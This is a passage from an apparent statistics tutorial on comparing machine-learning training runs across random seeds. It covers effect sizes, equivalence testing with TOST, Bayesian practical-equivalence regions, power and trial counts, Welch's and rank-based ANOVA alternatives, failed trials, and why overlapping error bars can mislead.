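Differences of 0.004, 0.003 and −0.001 have ranks 3, 2 and 1, so r is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or 0.67. On one data set, the pre-trained network was significantly better than a standard molecular fingerprint, but r was only 0.30. If the repeats were independent, an r of 0.30 would have a p-value of about 0.0002 with 199 repeats and 0.24 with 20. However, r depends more on how consistently a model wins than on how much it wins by. A model that won every repeat by a tiny margin would have an r of 1, which is the value the pre-trained network had in many of its other comparisons.

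### Measuring the size of a difference

The simplest measure is the difference in AUC, reported with its confidence interval. For B minus A, the 95% interval runs from −0.003 to 0.015 with 10 trials each and from 0.003 to 0.009 with 100 trials each. The extra trials make the estimate more precise but don't make the difference look larger.

Cohen's d divides the difference by the standard deviation, so studies that use different scales can be compared. It is 0.6 for A and B and 1.9 for A and C. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. These labels can mislead here because d, like eta-squared, depends on how much results vary between training runs. If the standard deviation were 0.003, d for A and B would be 2, which counts as large, although B would still be only 0.006 better.

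Another option is the probability of outperforming, the chance that a trial of one method scores higher than a trial of another. One can estimate it the same way as AUC, by comparing every trial of one method with every trial of the other. Oh (2026), in *Position*, reports that Bouthillier and colleagues recommend a probability of at least 75% before claiming that one method is better. If the detectors' scores are normally distributed, the probability is 66% for B over A, 82% for C over B and 91% for C over A. C therefore meets the threshold against both other detectors, but B does not meet it against A.

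This measure suits a laboratory that will train its chosen method once and use whatever model results. More trials make the estimate of the probability more precise but don't push it towards 100%. But the probability, like Cohen's d, depends on the training noise. With a standard deviation of 0.003, B would beat A in 92% of comparisons and pass easily.

A difference in average score can also hide large variation between tasks. Oh examined ten public leaderboards, which rank models by their average score over many tasks, and applied three checks to each pair of leading models. The checks required that the gap in average score exceed 0.2 standard deviations of the task-by-task differences, that the higher-ranked model win on more than 60% of tasks, and that reversing the ranking require removing more than 20% of tasks. More than half of the pairs failed at least one check. It is fairly easy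 to fail one of three checks, but on the language benchmark MMLU, more than 30% of pairs still failed at least one however leniently Oh set any single threshold.

### Testing whether two methods are equivalent

A p-value of 0.20 does not show that A and B are equally good. To support that claim, the laboratory has to choose an equivalence margin, the difference below which it would treat two methods as equal in practice, and then rule out a larger difference. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, or TOST. Schuirmann introduced it in 1987 for drug research, where the maker of a generic drug must show that the body absorbs it much as it does the original. Knopov and Shvai adapt TOST to repeated training.

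Let D be the observed difference, SE its standard error and δ the margin. The laboratory calculates

T₋ = (D + δ) ÷ SE and T₊ = (D − δ) ÷ SE

A large positive T₋ rules out a true difference of −δ or lower, and a large negative T₊ rules out one of δ or higher. The laboratory declares equivalence only if it can rule out both at the 5% level, so the larger of the two p-values must be below 0.05. It doesn't need to correct for running two tests. If the methods differ by δ or more, the true difference is at or beyond only one margin, so the laboratory can wrongly declare equivalence only if the test for that margin is in error.

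With 10 trials each and a margin of 0.01, T₋ is 3.58 and its p-value is 0.001, so A is very unlikely to be better than B by 0.01 or more. T₊ is −0.89, with a p-value of 0.19, so B could still be better by that much.

The laboratory can run the same test more simply by declaring equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The level is 90% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves 5% at one end of the interval.

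| | 10 trials each | 100 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 0.0045 | 0.0014 |
| p-value for a difference | 0.20 | 0.00003 |
| 90% interval for B minus A | −0.002 to 0.014 | 0.004 to 0.008 |
| p-value for equivalence within 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Shown to be different? | no | yes |
| Shown to be equivalent? | no | yes |

With 10 trials of each model, the laboratory can show neither a difference nor equivalence. With 100, it can show that B is better than A and that the difference is too small to matter to the laboratory.

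Knopov and Shvai found such a case among real models when they compared two learning rates (how far each training step moves the model) for BERT, using 25 matched pairs of trials. On the text-comparison task MNLI, accuracy differed by 0.0040, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.0028 to 0.0052. The interval excludes zero, so the difference was statistically significant, but it lies entirely below 0.01, so the results were equivalent within that margin. On the film reviews of SST-2, the interval ran from 0.0067 to 0.0101. Its upper end exceeded the 0.01 margin by 0.0001, but the whole interval was well within a margin of 0.02.

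The interval also distinguishes between two results that Tukey's test marked as significant. With 10 trials each, the 90% interval for C minus A runs from 0.011 to 0.027, so the gain is probably above the margin. For C minus B, it runs from 0.005 to 0.021, so C is better than B but perhaps not by enough to matter. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a looser rule. Two systems count as "separable" if their difference is significant and the observed gap exceeds the margin, "equivalent" if the 90% interval lies inside the margin, and "undetermined" otherwise. C and B would be separable under this rule, even though the true gap could be smaller than the margin.

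### Choosing the margin

The choice of margin can decide the result. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, tested every pair among six conditions for equivalence. Three of the 15 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 5 percentage points, and all 15 were equivalent with a margin of 10 points. For one pair that differed by 2.1 points, the p-value was 0.119 with the narrower margin and below 0.001 with the wider one.

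Researchers have to set the equivalence margin before they see the results. The protocol in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) fixes it at 2 percentage points of accuracy and forbids reading a non-significant difference as equivalence. Knopov and Shvai recommend setting it at the smallest difference that would change a practical decision, not the smallest the available trials could detect.

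A margin on AUC may hide differences that matter to a detector's users. The two detectors of harmful prompts mentioned earlier had average AUCs 0.007 apart, so they could count as equivalent under a margin of 0.01, although one caught clearly more harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate. A laboratory that knows what false-alarm rate it can tolerate should set its margin on the share of harmful prompts caught at that rate.

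Papers often claim that two methods perform equally well without setting a margin for what counts as equal. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (Shoeb, Tanvin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that saves computation by skipping updates for training examples whose error has stabilised. This method and an earlier one both averaged 94.85% accuracy over three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.17 points, and the paper describes the means as matching. If the trials are independent, however, the 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 0.4 points, so the data would support equivalence within half a point but not within 0.2 points.

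### The probability that a difference matters

TOST gives a yes or no, but the laboratory may prefer to know how likely it is that B's advantage exceeds 0.01. Bayesian methods give this probability. They start from a prior distribution, which describes beliefs about the difference before the experiment, and update it with the data to obtain a posterior distribution. In 2017, Benavoli, Corani, Demšar and Zaffalon recommended this approach for comparing classifiers. They define a region of practical equivalence, which serves as the margin, and calculate how much of the posterior distribution lies inside it.

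Suppose the laboratory starts by treating all values of the difference as equally likely. With 10 trials of each model and a region from −0.01 to 0.01, the results are as follows.

| Comparison | First is worse by more than 0.01 | Practically equivalent | First is better by more than 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and A | 0.1% | 81% | 19% |
| C and A | below 0.1% | 3% | 97% |

With 100 trials each, the probability that A and B are practically equivalent would be 99.7%.

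These figures are easier to use than a p-value. A laboratory that knows the cost of switching detectors can weigh it against a 19% chance of a worthwhile gain. With this neutral prior, though, the 0.1% for B and 19% for A are exactly the p-values of the two one-sided tests in TOST. Interpreting them as probabilities depends on accepting the prior. A sceptic who expected most new recipes to make little difference would use a different prior and get a figure below 19%. Knopov and Shvai also point out that the Bayesian method, unlike TOST, does not control how often one falsely declares equivalence and has no formula for the number of trials.

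### Why tests are still useful

The strongest reason to keep significance tests is that an observed difference can be large by chance. If A and B were equally good, their means would still differ by 0.01 or more in about 22% of experiments with three trials of each, and in about 2.5% of experiments with 10 trials of each. A researcher who looked only at the size of these differences would call them all worthwhile.

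*Phantom Gains* (2026), for example, trained language models on their own answers to see whether they improved. One method, based on majority votes, changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 percentage points in three trials with different seeds. A team that stopped after the first trial could have reported a gain of 4 points, but the three trials average close to zero. Another method gained between 5.6 and 6.9 points in every trial.

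Tests do not always give this protection. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one learning method ten times with the same settings but different seeds, then split the runs into two groups of five. A t-test over the whole course of training found a difference between the groups, with a p-value of 0.0016. If the test were valid and the split random, a p-value that low would occur about once in 600 attempts, so either the test was probably invalid or the split was not random.

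A significant result can also be hard to repeat. According to Oh, Berrar showed in 2024 that results with p-values near the threshold have a low probability of replicating. For example, suppose a laboratory obtains a p-value of exactly 0.05 and the true difference equals the observed one. A second experiment of the same size is as likely to find a smaller difference as a larger one, so it has only about a 50% chance of being significant.

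*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) defends a deliberately strict test to guard against claiming too much. Du trained image and text classifiers with and without small changes to the training recipe, using three seeds for each comparison. On a collection of news headlines, two changes raised accuracy by 0.64 and 1.03 points. Welch's test gave p-values of 0.03 and 0.003, while Du's preferred sign-flip test gave 0.24 for both.

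The sign-flip test takes the differences within matched pairs and compares their average with the averages obtained by reversing the signs of some or all of them. Three pairs have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations of signs. Even if the new method wins all three, the observed combination and its reverse are equally extreme, so the two-sided p-value is at least 2 ÷ 8, or 0.25. An exact sign test, which only counts wins, has the same minimum. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a case with differences of 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002, where the exact p-value is 0.25 and the 95% interval from the t distribution runs from −0.023 to 0.069.

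| Matched pairs | Lowest possible two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |

With three seeds, Du's rule can never allow a claim of improvement, so it cannot distinguish a real gain from noise. Du expects it to detect moderate gains with five or more seeds, but an exact test needs at least six pairs to produce a p-value below 0.05. The experiments also don't show that Welch's test was wrong about the headlines. Du checked for false positives by comparing a recipe with itself, but both runs used the same seeds, so the scores were identical and gave no information about how often the test errs.

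### How many trials a comparison needs

If a test rarely detects real differences, failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. A test's power is its probability of detecting a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* suggested using power analysis to help choose the number of trials. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, then explained how to do this for the t-test and for bootstrap confidence intervals, and warned that the calculated error rates can be inaccurate when assumptions are violated.

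The formula follows from the standard error. With n trials per method and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two means has a standard error of σ × √(2 ÷ n). The result is significant if the observed difference exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences scatter around the true difference Δ, and 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below it. The power is therefore 80% when that point coincides with the threshold, which means that Δ equals 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

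n = 2 × (2.80 × σ ÷ Δ)²

To detect a true gap of 0.006 when the standard deviation is 0.010, the laboratory needs about 44 trials per method. It ran 10, which gives a power of only about 25%, so if B is 0.006 better than A, the experiment had about a three-in-four chance of missing the difference.

Low power also exaggerates the differences that reach significance. With 10 trials each, an observed gap must be at least 0.0094 to be significant. If the true gap is 0.006, every significant result in B's favour will overstate it by more than half. A field that publishes only significant results from small experiments will report gains that are too large.

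The number of trials needed to detect a difference grows with the square of the ratio of noise to difference, so halving the difference quadruples the number of trials. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on training language models by reinforcement learning, applies the formula to a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 trials per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99. The 3-point gain has the same ratio to the noise as the gap between A and B.

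Matching can reduce the number of runs needed. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running about 10 seeds as a pilot, measuring the standard deviation s of the matched differences, and choosing the smallest improvement Δ that would matter. The required number of pairs is then (2.80 × s ÷ Δ)². For A and B, this again gives 44 pairs if the methods' scores are uncorrelated, and 22 if their correlation is 0.5.

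The number of seeds needed to detect a difference also depends on the measure. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares learning agents with and without a memory. Detecting a true difference of 20 percentage points takes 3 matched seeds, 10 points takes 11, and 5 points takes 43. If one records only whether each trial learned the task, a 10-point difference takes 93 seeds and a 5-point difference takes 369, because a yes-or-no result discards most of the information in a score.

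In the same study, estimating the gap to within 5 points takes 21 seeds for the maps in the test set, but 178 if the estimate must also hold for new maps. With only 64 maps in the test set, no number of seeds would be enough to estimate the success of the agent without memory on new maps that precisely. Likewise, if only the seed changes between trials, the 44 trials for A and B apply only to the laboratory's own test messages.

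Nugent and Deng (2026), in *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, show how too few trials can hide a real difference. They trained image-analysis networks on deliberately difficult scenes and measured the worst error that a search could find. In estimating surface orientation, ordinary training had a worst-case error 1.63 times that of their method. With five seeds each, this comparison was not quite significant (p = 0.056), and neither were two others.

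They then used the scatter in the original results to simulate experiments in which the competing methods' errors were 1.5 times as large as their own method's. The power was 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with 10 and 0.84 with 15. A replication with 15 seeds found significant differences from all four competing methods, each with a p-value of 0.002 or lower. The ratio to ordinary training was 1.62, almost unchanged. Readers who judged the first experiment by the estimated size of the difference would have reached the right conclusion, although they could not have been confident of it with only five seeds.

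### Two trials where twelve were needed

Proving equivalence can take even more trials than detecting a difference. If two methods are exactly equal, the number per method for 80% power is approximately

n = 2 × (2.93 × σ ÷ δ)²

The factor is 1.645 + 1.28 because the test uses a 5% threshold at each end and splits the 20% risk of failure between the ends. If the standard deviation and the margin are both 0.010, the laboratory needs 18 trials per method. If B is really 0.006 better than A, it needs about 78, because only 0.004 remains between the true difference and the margin.

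Knopov and Shvai applied this reasoning to a published comparison of two ways of training energy-based models, which can classify images and judge whether an image is unlike the training data. An earlier study by Knopov had run each method twice and measured how well the models recognised unfamiliar images, averaging AUC over five test sets. The means were 0.702 and 0.708. Knopov and Shvai set the margin at 0.01 because a smaller gain would not justify the extra complexity of the newer method.

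The test could not establish equivalence. Its p-value was 0.33, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043, almost four times as wide as the equivalence range of −0.01 to 0.01. An estimated difference near zero would probably not have changed this. With two trials per method and the observed variance, the interval would typically extend 0.023 either side of the estimate, so it would fit inside the equivalence range only if the trials happened to agree unusually closely. In simulations based on the observed variance, equally good methods passed the test about 3% of the time.

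With 12 trials per method, the probability would be about 80% if the methods were exactly equal. If the true difference were the observed 0.0056, the probability would fall to 36%, and reaching 80% would take about 42 trials per method. A smaller margin also requires more trials. If the methods were equal, a margin of 0.005 would require 45 trials each, while Knopov and Shvai recommend a minimum of five for a margin of 0.02.

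Even if the two methods were equivalent on average, they could still differ on individual test sets. The newer method's mean AUC was 0.028 higher on photographs of house numbers and 0.012 lower on one set of indoor and outdoor scenes. Both gaps are larger than the margin, but they partly cancel in the average.

The estimate of 12 trials is very uncertain because it relies on a variance calculated from only two trials per method. Even if the scores follow bell curves with equal variances, the data are compatible with needing anywhere from 4 to about 430 trials. Knopov and Shvai therefore recommend running a pilot of four to six trials per method to estimate the variance, then a new set of trials for the test itself. Reusing the pilot trials would make the number of trials depend on the data being tested, which could change the rate of false positives.

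Even a five-trial pilot often leads to an experiment that is too small. Knopov and Shvai tried the procedure on their collection of 1,000 image classifiers, drawing both methods' trials from it so that the true difference was zero. About two-thirds of the pilots led to too few trials. The experiments were supposed to establish equivalence 80% of the time, but did so only 60% with a margin of 0.01 and 66% with a margin of 0.0173.

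One reason is that a variance estimated from a few trials is more often too low than too high. Another is that some seeds produced much worse classifiers, and small pilots tend to miss them. Ten pilot trials have a 60% chance of including none of the worst 5% of seeds. Planning with the upper end of a confidence interval for the variance, instead of the estimate itself, raised the success rates to 78% and 80% but required about 50% more trials.

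## Whether unequal variances and failed trials invalidate the F test

The unusually bad seeds that small pilots tend to miss can also make scores violate the F test's assumptions of equal variances and normal distributions. Defenders of ANOVA say it tolerates moderate violations, while critics argue that training scores violate the assumptions too badly. Who is right depends largely on whether all methods have the same number of trials and whether the laboratory tests all the methods together or compares particular pairs.

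### Why equal numbers of trials help

Suppose a laboratory runs 5 trials of an expensive method and 20 of a cheap one. The expensive method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.03 and the cheap one's 0.01. The ordinary t-test pools the two variances, weighting each by its degrees of freedom:

pooled variance = (4 × 0.03² + 19 × 0.01²) ÷ 23 = 0.00024

The pooled variance of 0.00024 gives the difference between the means a standard error of √[0.00024 × (1/5 + 1/20)], or 0.0077. Welch's test uses each method's own variance, which gives √(0.03²/5 + 0.01²/20), or 0.0136. The pooled standard error is too small because pooling gives most of the weight to the stable method's variance, while nearly all the uncertainty comes from the erratic method. If the two methods had the same true mean, the pooled test would give a significant result about a quarter of the time.

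The error reverses if the erratic method has the 20 trials. The pooled standard error is then 0.0138, compared with 0.0081 for Welch's, so the pooled test rarely gives a false positive but misses many real differences.

The defenders are right when the comparison is between two methods with the same number of trials. The two formulas then give the same standard error, and only the degrees of freedom differ. With 10 trials each and standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.01, Welch's test has 11 degrees of freedom instead of 18, which raises the threshold from 2.10 to 2.20 standard errors. The ordinary test's risk of a false positive is about 6% instead of 5%.

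Equal numbers of trials protect the F test less against unequal variances when there are more methods. Suppose three methods have 10 trials each and standard deviations of 0.002, 0.002 and 0.03. Almost all the variation, both between and within methods, comes from the third. If the true means are equal, F is close to the square of a t statistic with 9 degrees of freedom. The 5% threshold for F is 3.35, which corresponds to a t of 1.83, and t is beyond 1.83 in either direction in 10% of experiments. The joint test therefore gives twice as many false positives as it should in this extreme case, and fewer when the variances differ less.

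Unequal variances can distort comparisons of pairs much more. A difference of 0.005 between the two stable methods is only 0.64 standard errors with the pooled variance but 5.6 with their own variances, so Tukey's HSD would miss it. Tukey's HSD can also find differences too easily. A difference of 0.020 between the erratic method and a stable one passes Tukey's threshold of 0.019, but it is only 2.1 standard errors with those two methods' own variances, which would not be significant even in a single Welch's test.

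### What real training scores look like

Knopov and Shvai examined how accuracy was distributed across seeds in their 1,000 small image classifiers. The accuracies had a skewness of −1.80, which indicates a long tail of poor results; a symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0. The worst model was 0.08 below the median, or about six standard deviations. The 25 copies of BERT had less skewed scores on three language tasks, and a normality test did not reject a normal distribution on any of them. With only 25 trials, however, such a test can easily miss a moderate departure from normality.

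Skewness often harms a comparison less than one might expect, because the skewness of the two means cancels in their difference if the methods have equally skewed scores and the same number of trials. Knopov and Shvai ran equivalence tests using Welch's standard error, and their results support this. They drew both groups from the 1,000 classifiers and shifted one by exactly the equivalence margin, so that declaring equivalence would be an error. With 2 to 50 trials per group, the error rate never exceeded 5.5%.

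The standard deviations for BERT ranged from 0.002 to 0.061 across tasks, although the training recipe was the same. This variation makes it risky to pool trials from several tasks into one estimate of noise, but it does not show that two methods have unequal variances on the same task.

Evidence that variances differ between methods on the same task is harder to find, because a few trials give a poor estimate of variance. In the comparison of energy-based models, one method's variance was 9.5 times the other's, but each variance was estimated from two trials, and a test of equal variances gives a p-value of about 0.4. Among Shamim and colleagues' jet-engine networks, the largest variance was nearly 20 times the smallest. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if five methods had equal true variances and five trials each, the largest sample variance would be more than 25 times the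 smallest in 5% of experiments.

An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues, 2020), defends using ANOVA to compare seeds. The team adapted BERT to four language tasks in 2,100 trials, combining seeds for the final layer's starting weights with seeds for the data order. They used ANOVA to compare the best and worst seeds of each kind, and all eight p-values were below 0.05. They argued that ANOVA tolerates somewhat unequal variances when groups are the same size, and scores that are not normally distributed when groups are large.

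The groups were equal in size, with 15 or 25 trials each, so the argument is reasonable. However, on two tasks the scores formed two separate clusters, because some trials failed and scored little better than guessing. Trials with the worst seeds failed more often, so the groups' score distributions differed in shape as well as in mean.

Dodge and colleagues picked the best and worst seeds after seeing the results, which is a bigger problem than the shape of the scores. Among 25 equally good seeds with bell-shaped scores, the best and worst averages would typically be about 2.8 standard errors apart, which gives a p-value near 0.01. Five of the eight published p-values lie between 0.003 and 0.033, so chance could explain them. The other three are about 0.0003 or lower and are much stronger evidence that some seeds are better than others.

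### Tests that do not pool the variance

Welch's ANOVA tests whether several means are equal without assuming equal variances. It gives each method a weight wᵢ = nᵢ ÷ sᵢ², so a precisely measured mean counts for more, and calculates

F = [Σ wᵢ(ȳᵢ − ȳ_w)² ÷ (k − 1)] ÷ [1 + 2(k − 2) ÷ (k² − 1) × Σ (1 − wᵢ/W)² ÷ (nᵢ − 1)]

Here ȳ_w is the weighted mean of all methods and W is the sum of the weights. The second bracket, usually slightly above 1, corrects for having to estimate the variances.

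Suppose the two stable methods have means of 0.850 and 0.855 and the erratic one has a mean of 0.852. Ordinary ANOVA gives an F of 0.21 and a p-value of 0.81, while Welch's version gives an F of 15.0 and a p-value of 0.0002. Using Welch's version when the variances are equal has little downside. For detectors A, B and C, it lowers F from 9.43 to 9.10 and raises the p-value from 0.0008 to 0.002.

The Games–Howell test is the matching follow-up to Welch's ANOVA, and Statistics By Jim's *Welch's ANOVA Compared to Classic One-Way ANOVA* uses it in its worked example. The test compares each pair using that pair's variances and degrees of freedom, and takes its threshold from the studentized range, as Tukey's test does. The gap between the two stable methods is 5.6 standard errors, which exceeds the threshold of 2.55.

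Some researchers first test whether the variances are equal and use Welch's version only if they are not. The Brown–Forsythe test replaces each score with its distance from its method's median and runs a one-way ANOVA on the distances. This test is useful for describing the data but unreliable for deciding whether to use Welch's version, because small experiments often fail to detect unequal variances. With two methods, 10 trials each and bell-shaped scores, even the most sensitive test of variances misses the difference about half the time when one method's standard deviation is twice the other's. Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017) therefore recommend Welch's t-test as the default for two groups.

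*RetroTAC* (2026), which predicts how hard certain drug molecules are to make, reports a variance ratio of 4.7 between models on one measure. Levene's test, which resembles Brown–Forsythe but usually measures distances from the mean, gave a p-value of 0.088. Tests rejected a normal distribution in 2 of 12 cases. The study still uses repeated-measures ANOVA and Tukey's HSD. A p-value of 0.088 is not evidence that the variances are equal. Repeated-measures ANOVA also depends on the variances of the differences between models, which neither Levene's test nor the normality tests check.

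*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model designs using single runs for its main results, which it checks with a one-sided Welch's test on three seeds. The new design beat three alternatives with p-values below 0.005. A p-value that low, with three trials per method, requires a gap of at least 4.6 standard errors, or 9.9 if nearly all the variance comes from one method. The gaps were large compared with the observed noise, but three trials cannot rule out that training occasionally fails.

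### Rank and permutation tests

Researchers who distrust the bell curve often turn to ranks. The Kruskal–Wallis test ranks all N scores together, from lowest to highest, and compares the methods' average ranks r̄ᵢ:

H = 12 ÷ [N(N + 1)] × Σ nᵢ[r̄ᵢ − (N + 1)/2]²

A large H in the Kruskal–Wallis test means that some methods' trials tend to rank above others', not necessarily that the methods' means differ. The test compares medians only if all the distributions have the same shape and spread, so using ranks does not solve the problem of unequal variances. With two methods, the test is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney test.

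A permutation test shuffles the method labels among the scores many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. The scores need not be normally distributed, but the labels must be interchangeable, which means that the methods have identical distributions. In the example with 5 and 20 trials, shuffling spreads the more variable scores over both groups. The test is then equivalent to using a standard error of about 0.0077, so it is wrong in the same way as the pooled t-test. Shuffling Welch's t statistic instead of the raw difference largely corrects this in bigger samples.

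Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, measured how often such tests give false positives. They drew two groups of equal size from distributions with the same mean, or the same median for the rank tests. They repeated this 1,000 times per setting and counted the results that were significant at the 5% level.

| True distributions | False positives, t-test and Welch's test | False positives, rank tests |
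|---|---|---|
| Two bell curves, one twice as wide | Near 5% | Near 5%, except in very small samples |
| Two distributions with two peaks, one twice as wide | Near 5% with 10 or more trials | Above 10% at every sample size |
| Two distributions with a long upper tail, one twice as wide | About 7%, even with 50 trials | At most 5% with more than 10 trials |
| A bell curve and a wider distribution with a long upper tail | About 10%, even in large samples | High |

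In the simulations, Welch's test always gave slightly fewer false positives than the ordinary t-test. Colas and colleagues therefore recommend it, with a stricter significance level such as 1% when the shape of the score distribution is in doubt. The difference was small, as expected, because the two tests have the same standard error when groups are of equal size. The simulations did not include unequal group sizes, where Welch's test matters most, or joint tests of three or more methods.

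When the team compared a bell curve with a long-tailed distribution of the same width, the rank tests produced more false positives as the samples grew. This suggests that the tests were detecting a real difference between the distributions. Two distributions can have the same median even though a random score from one is higher than a random score from the other more than half the time. Rank tests can detect that difference, so the results are false positives only if the researcher wanted to compare medians.

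The study also advises against permutation tests with fewer than 10 trials per group, but its own figures cast doubt on its reason. With three trials per group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2 ÷ 20, or 0.10, and a correctly calculated test could never be significant at the 5% level. The simulated test was significant in 12% of experiments with a modest true difference, probably because of how the program counted ties. The advice against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 50 trials is better founded, since a small sample represents the whole distribution poorly.

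Real scores caused fewer problems than the most extreme simulated ones. The team trained two reinforcement-learning algorithms 192 times each, and their scores had standard deviations of 1.31 and 1.51. When the team shifted the scores to have equal centres, only one rank-based test gave slightly more false positives. In their 2018 study, Colas and colleagues had split real scores, which apparently had two peaks, into pairs of small groups. Welch's test gave slightly more than 5% false positives, and the bootstrap gave about 10%.

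### Demšar's objection to ANOVA across data sets

Many studies compare methods using one average score per method on each of several data sets. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, advised against repeated-measures ANOVA for this design. He considered non-normality a minor problem and objected mainly to the assumption of sphericity, which requires the difference in scores between two methods to have the same variance for every pair of methods. Two versions of one algorithm may differ by about the same small amount on every data set, while a neural network and a decision tree may differ greatly on some and hardly at all on others. Demšar saw no reason to expect equal variances in such cases, and warned that violations affect follow-up tests even more than the joint test.

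His own data illustrate the warning. He measured the AUC of the decision-tree method C4.5 on 14 data sets, once with default settings and once with each of three kinds of tuning. Across the six pairs of versions, the variance of the difference ranges from 0.00034 to 0.00103. A repeated-measures ANOVA on these scores gives F(3, 39) = 4.4, which remains significant after the Greenhouse–Geisser correction. Tukey's HSD then finds the fully tuned version better than the default, because the gap of 0.022 exceeds the threshold of 0.019. But the difference between these two versions varies more than average. If the standard error is calculated from this pair's variance alone, the gap is 2.75 standard errors, below the 2.94 needed for significance when comparing four methods.

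Demšar recommended the Friedman test instead. It ranks the k methods separately on each of N data sets and compares their average ranks Rⱼ:

χ² = 12N ÷ [k(k + 1)] × [Σ Rⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4]

A version by Iman and Davenport, which is less conservative, converts this to

F = (N − 1)χ² ÷ [N(k − 1) − χ²]

The four versions of C4.5 have average ranks of 3.14 for the default and 2.00, 2.89 and 1.96 for the tuned versions. These ranks give a χ² of 9.28 and an F of 3.69, and the F is above the 5% threshold of 2.85. The Nemenyi test, which is used after the Friedman test as Tukey's is used after ANOVA, requires average ranks to differ by at least 1.25. The largest gap is 1.18, so no pair differs significantly by this test.

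Ranking also prevents a huge gain on one data set from outweighing small losses on all the others, as it can with ordinary averages. Demšar thought that researchers usually prefer a method that does well on as many problems as possible, and that scores from unrelated problems may not be comparable. In the Friedman test, however, a win by 0.001 counts the same as a win by 0.1, so a laboratory that cares about the size of a gain has to report it separately. This is one reason Ash and colleagues prefer parametric tests and rely on their robustness to moderate violations of their assumptions.

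The joint test often gives the same result with ANOVA as with the Friedman test. Demšar cites Milton Friedman's 1940 comparison, in which the two tests agreed at the 5% level on 50 of 56 problems. Of the other six, only ANOVA was significant on two and only the Friedman test on four.

*Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification on TDC ADMET* (2026) compares 11 methods on 22 data sets about how the body handles drugs. It reports both a Friedman test and a repeated-measures ANOVA, and warns that the ANOVA p-values depend on the test's assumptions. *On Improving Graph Neural Networks for QSAR by Pre-training on Extended-Connectivity Fingerprints* uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two models' scores. It uses this test even where the scores looked normal, so that every task gets the same analysis.

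### When some trials fail

Suppose one of C's ten trials fails and produces a detector with an AUC of 0.50, no better than guessing. The other nine still average 0.861 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The Kruskal–Wallis figures below assume that the successful trials outrank one another as often as they would if their AUCs were normally distributed.

| | No failed trials | One failed trial of C |
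|---|---|---|
| C's mean AUC | 0.861 | 0.825 |
| C's standard deviation | 0.010 | 0.115 |
| p-value, ordinary ANOVA | 0.0008 | 0.73 |
| p-value, Welch's ANOVA | 0.002 | 0.39 |
| p-value, Kruskal–Wallis | 0.003 | 0.03 |

One failed trial moves C from the highest mean to the lowest and removes all evidence of a difference between the means. Welch's ANOVA accounts for the larger variance but still compares means, so it does not help. The Kruskal–Wallis test still detects a difference because it uses only the ranks of the scores, and the failed trial is one score ranked last.

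The mean is the right summary if the laboratory trains once and has to use the result, even when the detector fails, because failures are then part of the method's performance. But a laboratory would normally notice an AUC of 0.50 on its validation data, which it keeps separate from the test cases, and train again. The average of the successful trials then describes the detector it would use, and the failure rate shows how much extra training to expect. The median is less informative, because it would be nearly the same whether C failed in 1% or 30% of trials.

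Dodge and colleagues found that they could often recognise failing trials early, so they tested a procedure that starts many trials, stops the least promising and finishes the rest. On one task, with enough computing time for 20 full trials, the best plan was to start 41 and continue only the best 11 after 30% of training. A laboratory that does this should treat the stopping rule as part of the training method, fix it in advance and apply it to every method. Removing C's failed trial after seeing the test scores would favour C.

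Rare failures are dangerous mainly because an experiment may not contain any. If C failed in 5% of trials, its true mean would be 0.018 lower than the mean of its successful trials, which is nearly the whole gap between C and A. But ten trials would probably include no failure, and their standard deviation would then not reflect the risk of one. Knopov and Shvai warn that tests can then find two methods equivalent far more often than the stated error rate allows. After ten trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit for the true failure rate is still 26%.

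## What separate intervals and small standard deviations show

Two methods can differ even when their error bars overlap. Most readers of a published comparison never run a test, and they conclude from the error bars that two methods differ if the bars are apart and do not differ if they overlap. With detectors B and C, this rule would lead them to miss a difference. The 95% intervals overlap slightly, running from 0.841 to 0.855 for B and from 0.854 to 0.868 for C. Yet the gap of 0.013 between the means is 2.91 standard errors, and Welch's test gives a p-value of 0.009.

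### Why intervals can overlap when methods differ

With many trials, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of its mean. Two intervals therefore separate only when the gap between the means exceeds

1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂)

whereas the difference is already significant at the 5% level when the gap exceeds

1.96 × √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

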